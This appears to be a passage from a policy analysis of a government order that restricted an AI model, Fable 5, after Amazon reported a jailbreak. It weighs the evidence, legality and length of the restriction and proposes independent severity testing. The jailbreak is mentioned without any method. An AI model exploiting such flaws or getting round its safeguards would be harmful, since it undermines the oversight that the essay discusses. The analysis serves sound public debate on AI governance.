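Government reviewers do have advantages. They don't earn money from a launch, they can compare models from several companies, and they may have secret intelligence about who is trying to misuse them. But officials can also err, and their decision to restrict Fable 5 does worse on the four tests than Anthropic's decision to release it:

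| Test | The government's order of 12 June |
|---|---|
| Adequate evidence | The order followed a report of a technique whose results weaker models could match. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence |
| Following a stated rule | The executive order described a voluntary review. Nobody had published a rule on which jailbreaks justify a recall |
| Quick correction | The controls lasted 18 days, although Anthropic had pointed out on the first evening that other models could find the same flaws |
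| Outside checking | The letter gave no specific details of the security concern |

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems. Sol was released only to customers the administration had approved. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, also objected that appointees were deciding company by company, without a law or oversight.

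Part of the order is defensible. Officials had a warning from a credible company, and a short pause does much less harm than a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. Semafor also reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If true, that would have been a much better reason for haste than Amazon's report alone. But Semafor didn't know what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the subject with it. Precaution justifies a pause of a few days better than one of almost three weeks, since it doesn't take long to check whether weaker models can do the same thing.

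A harsh response to a reported flaw may also discourage people from reporting the next one. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. Companies that test each other's models could become more cautious too. Amazon employees were already joking that their company had "snitched", according to Herrera and Nolan.

On the night of the suspension, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Since then it has promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its engineers available during testing. This should give both the company and the government better evidence, but it helps the public less, because outsiders can't check a verdict based on classified tests unless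 the reviewers publish at least their reasons.

An agreed measure of severity might have prevented much of the dispute in June. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding would score at or near 0 on the severity scale that the two companies have since drafted with others. But Anthropic made that comparison itself while its best product was offline, so officials had some reason not to take its word. An independent laboratory could have run the same tasks on the same models within a day or two and given both sides a result that neither had produced.
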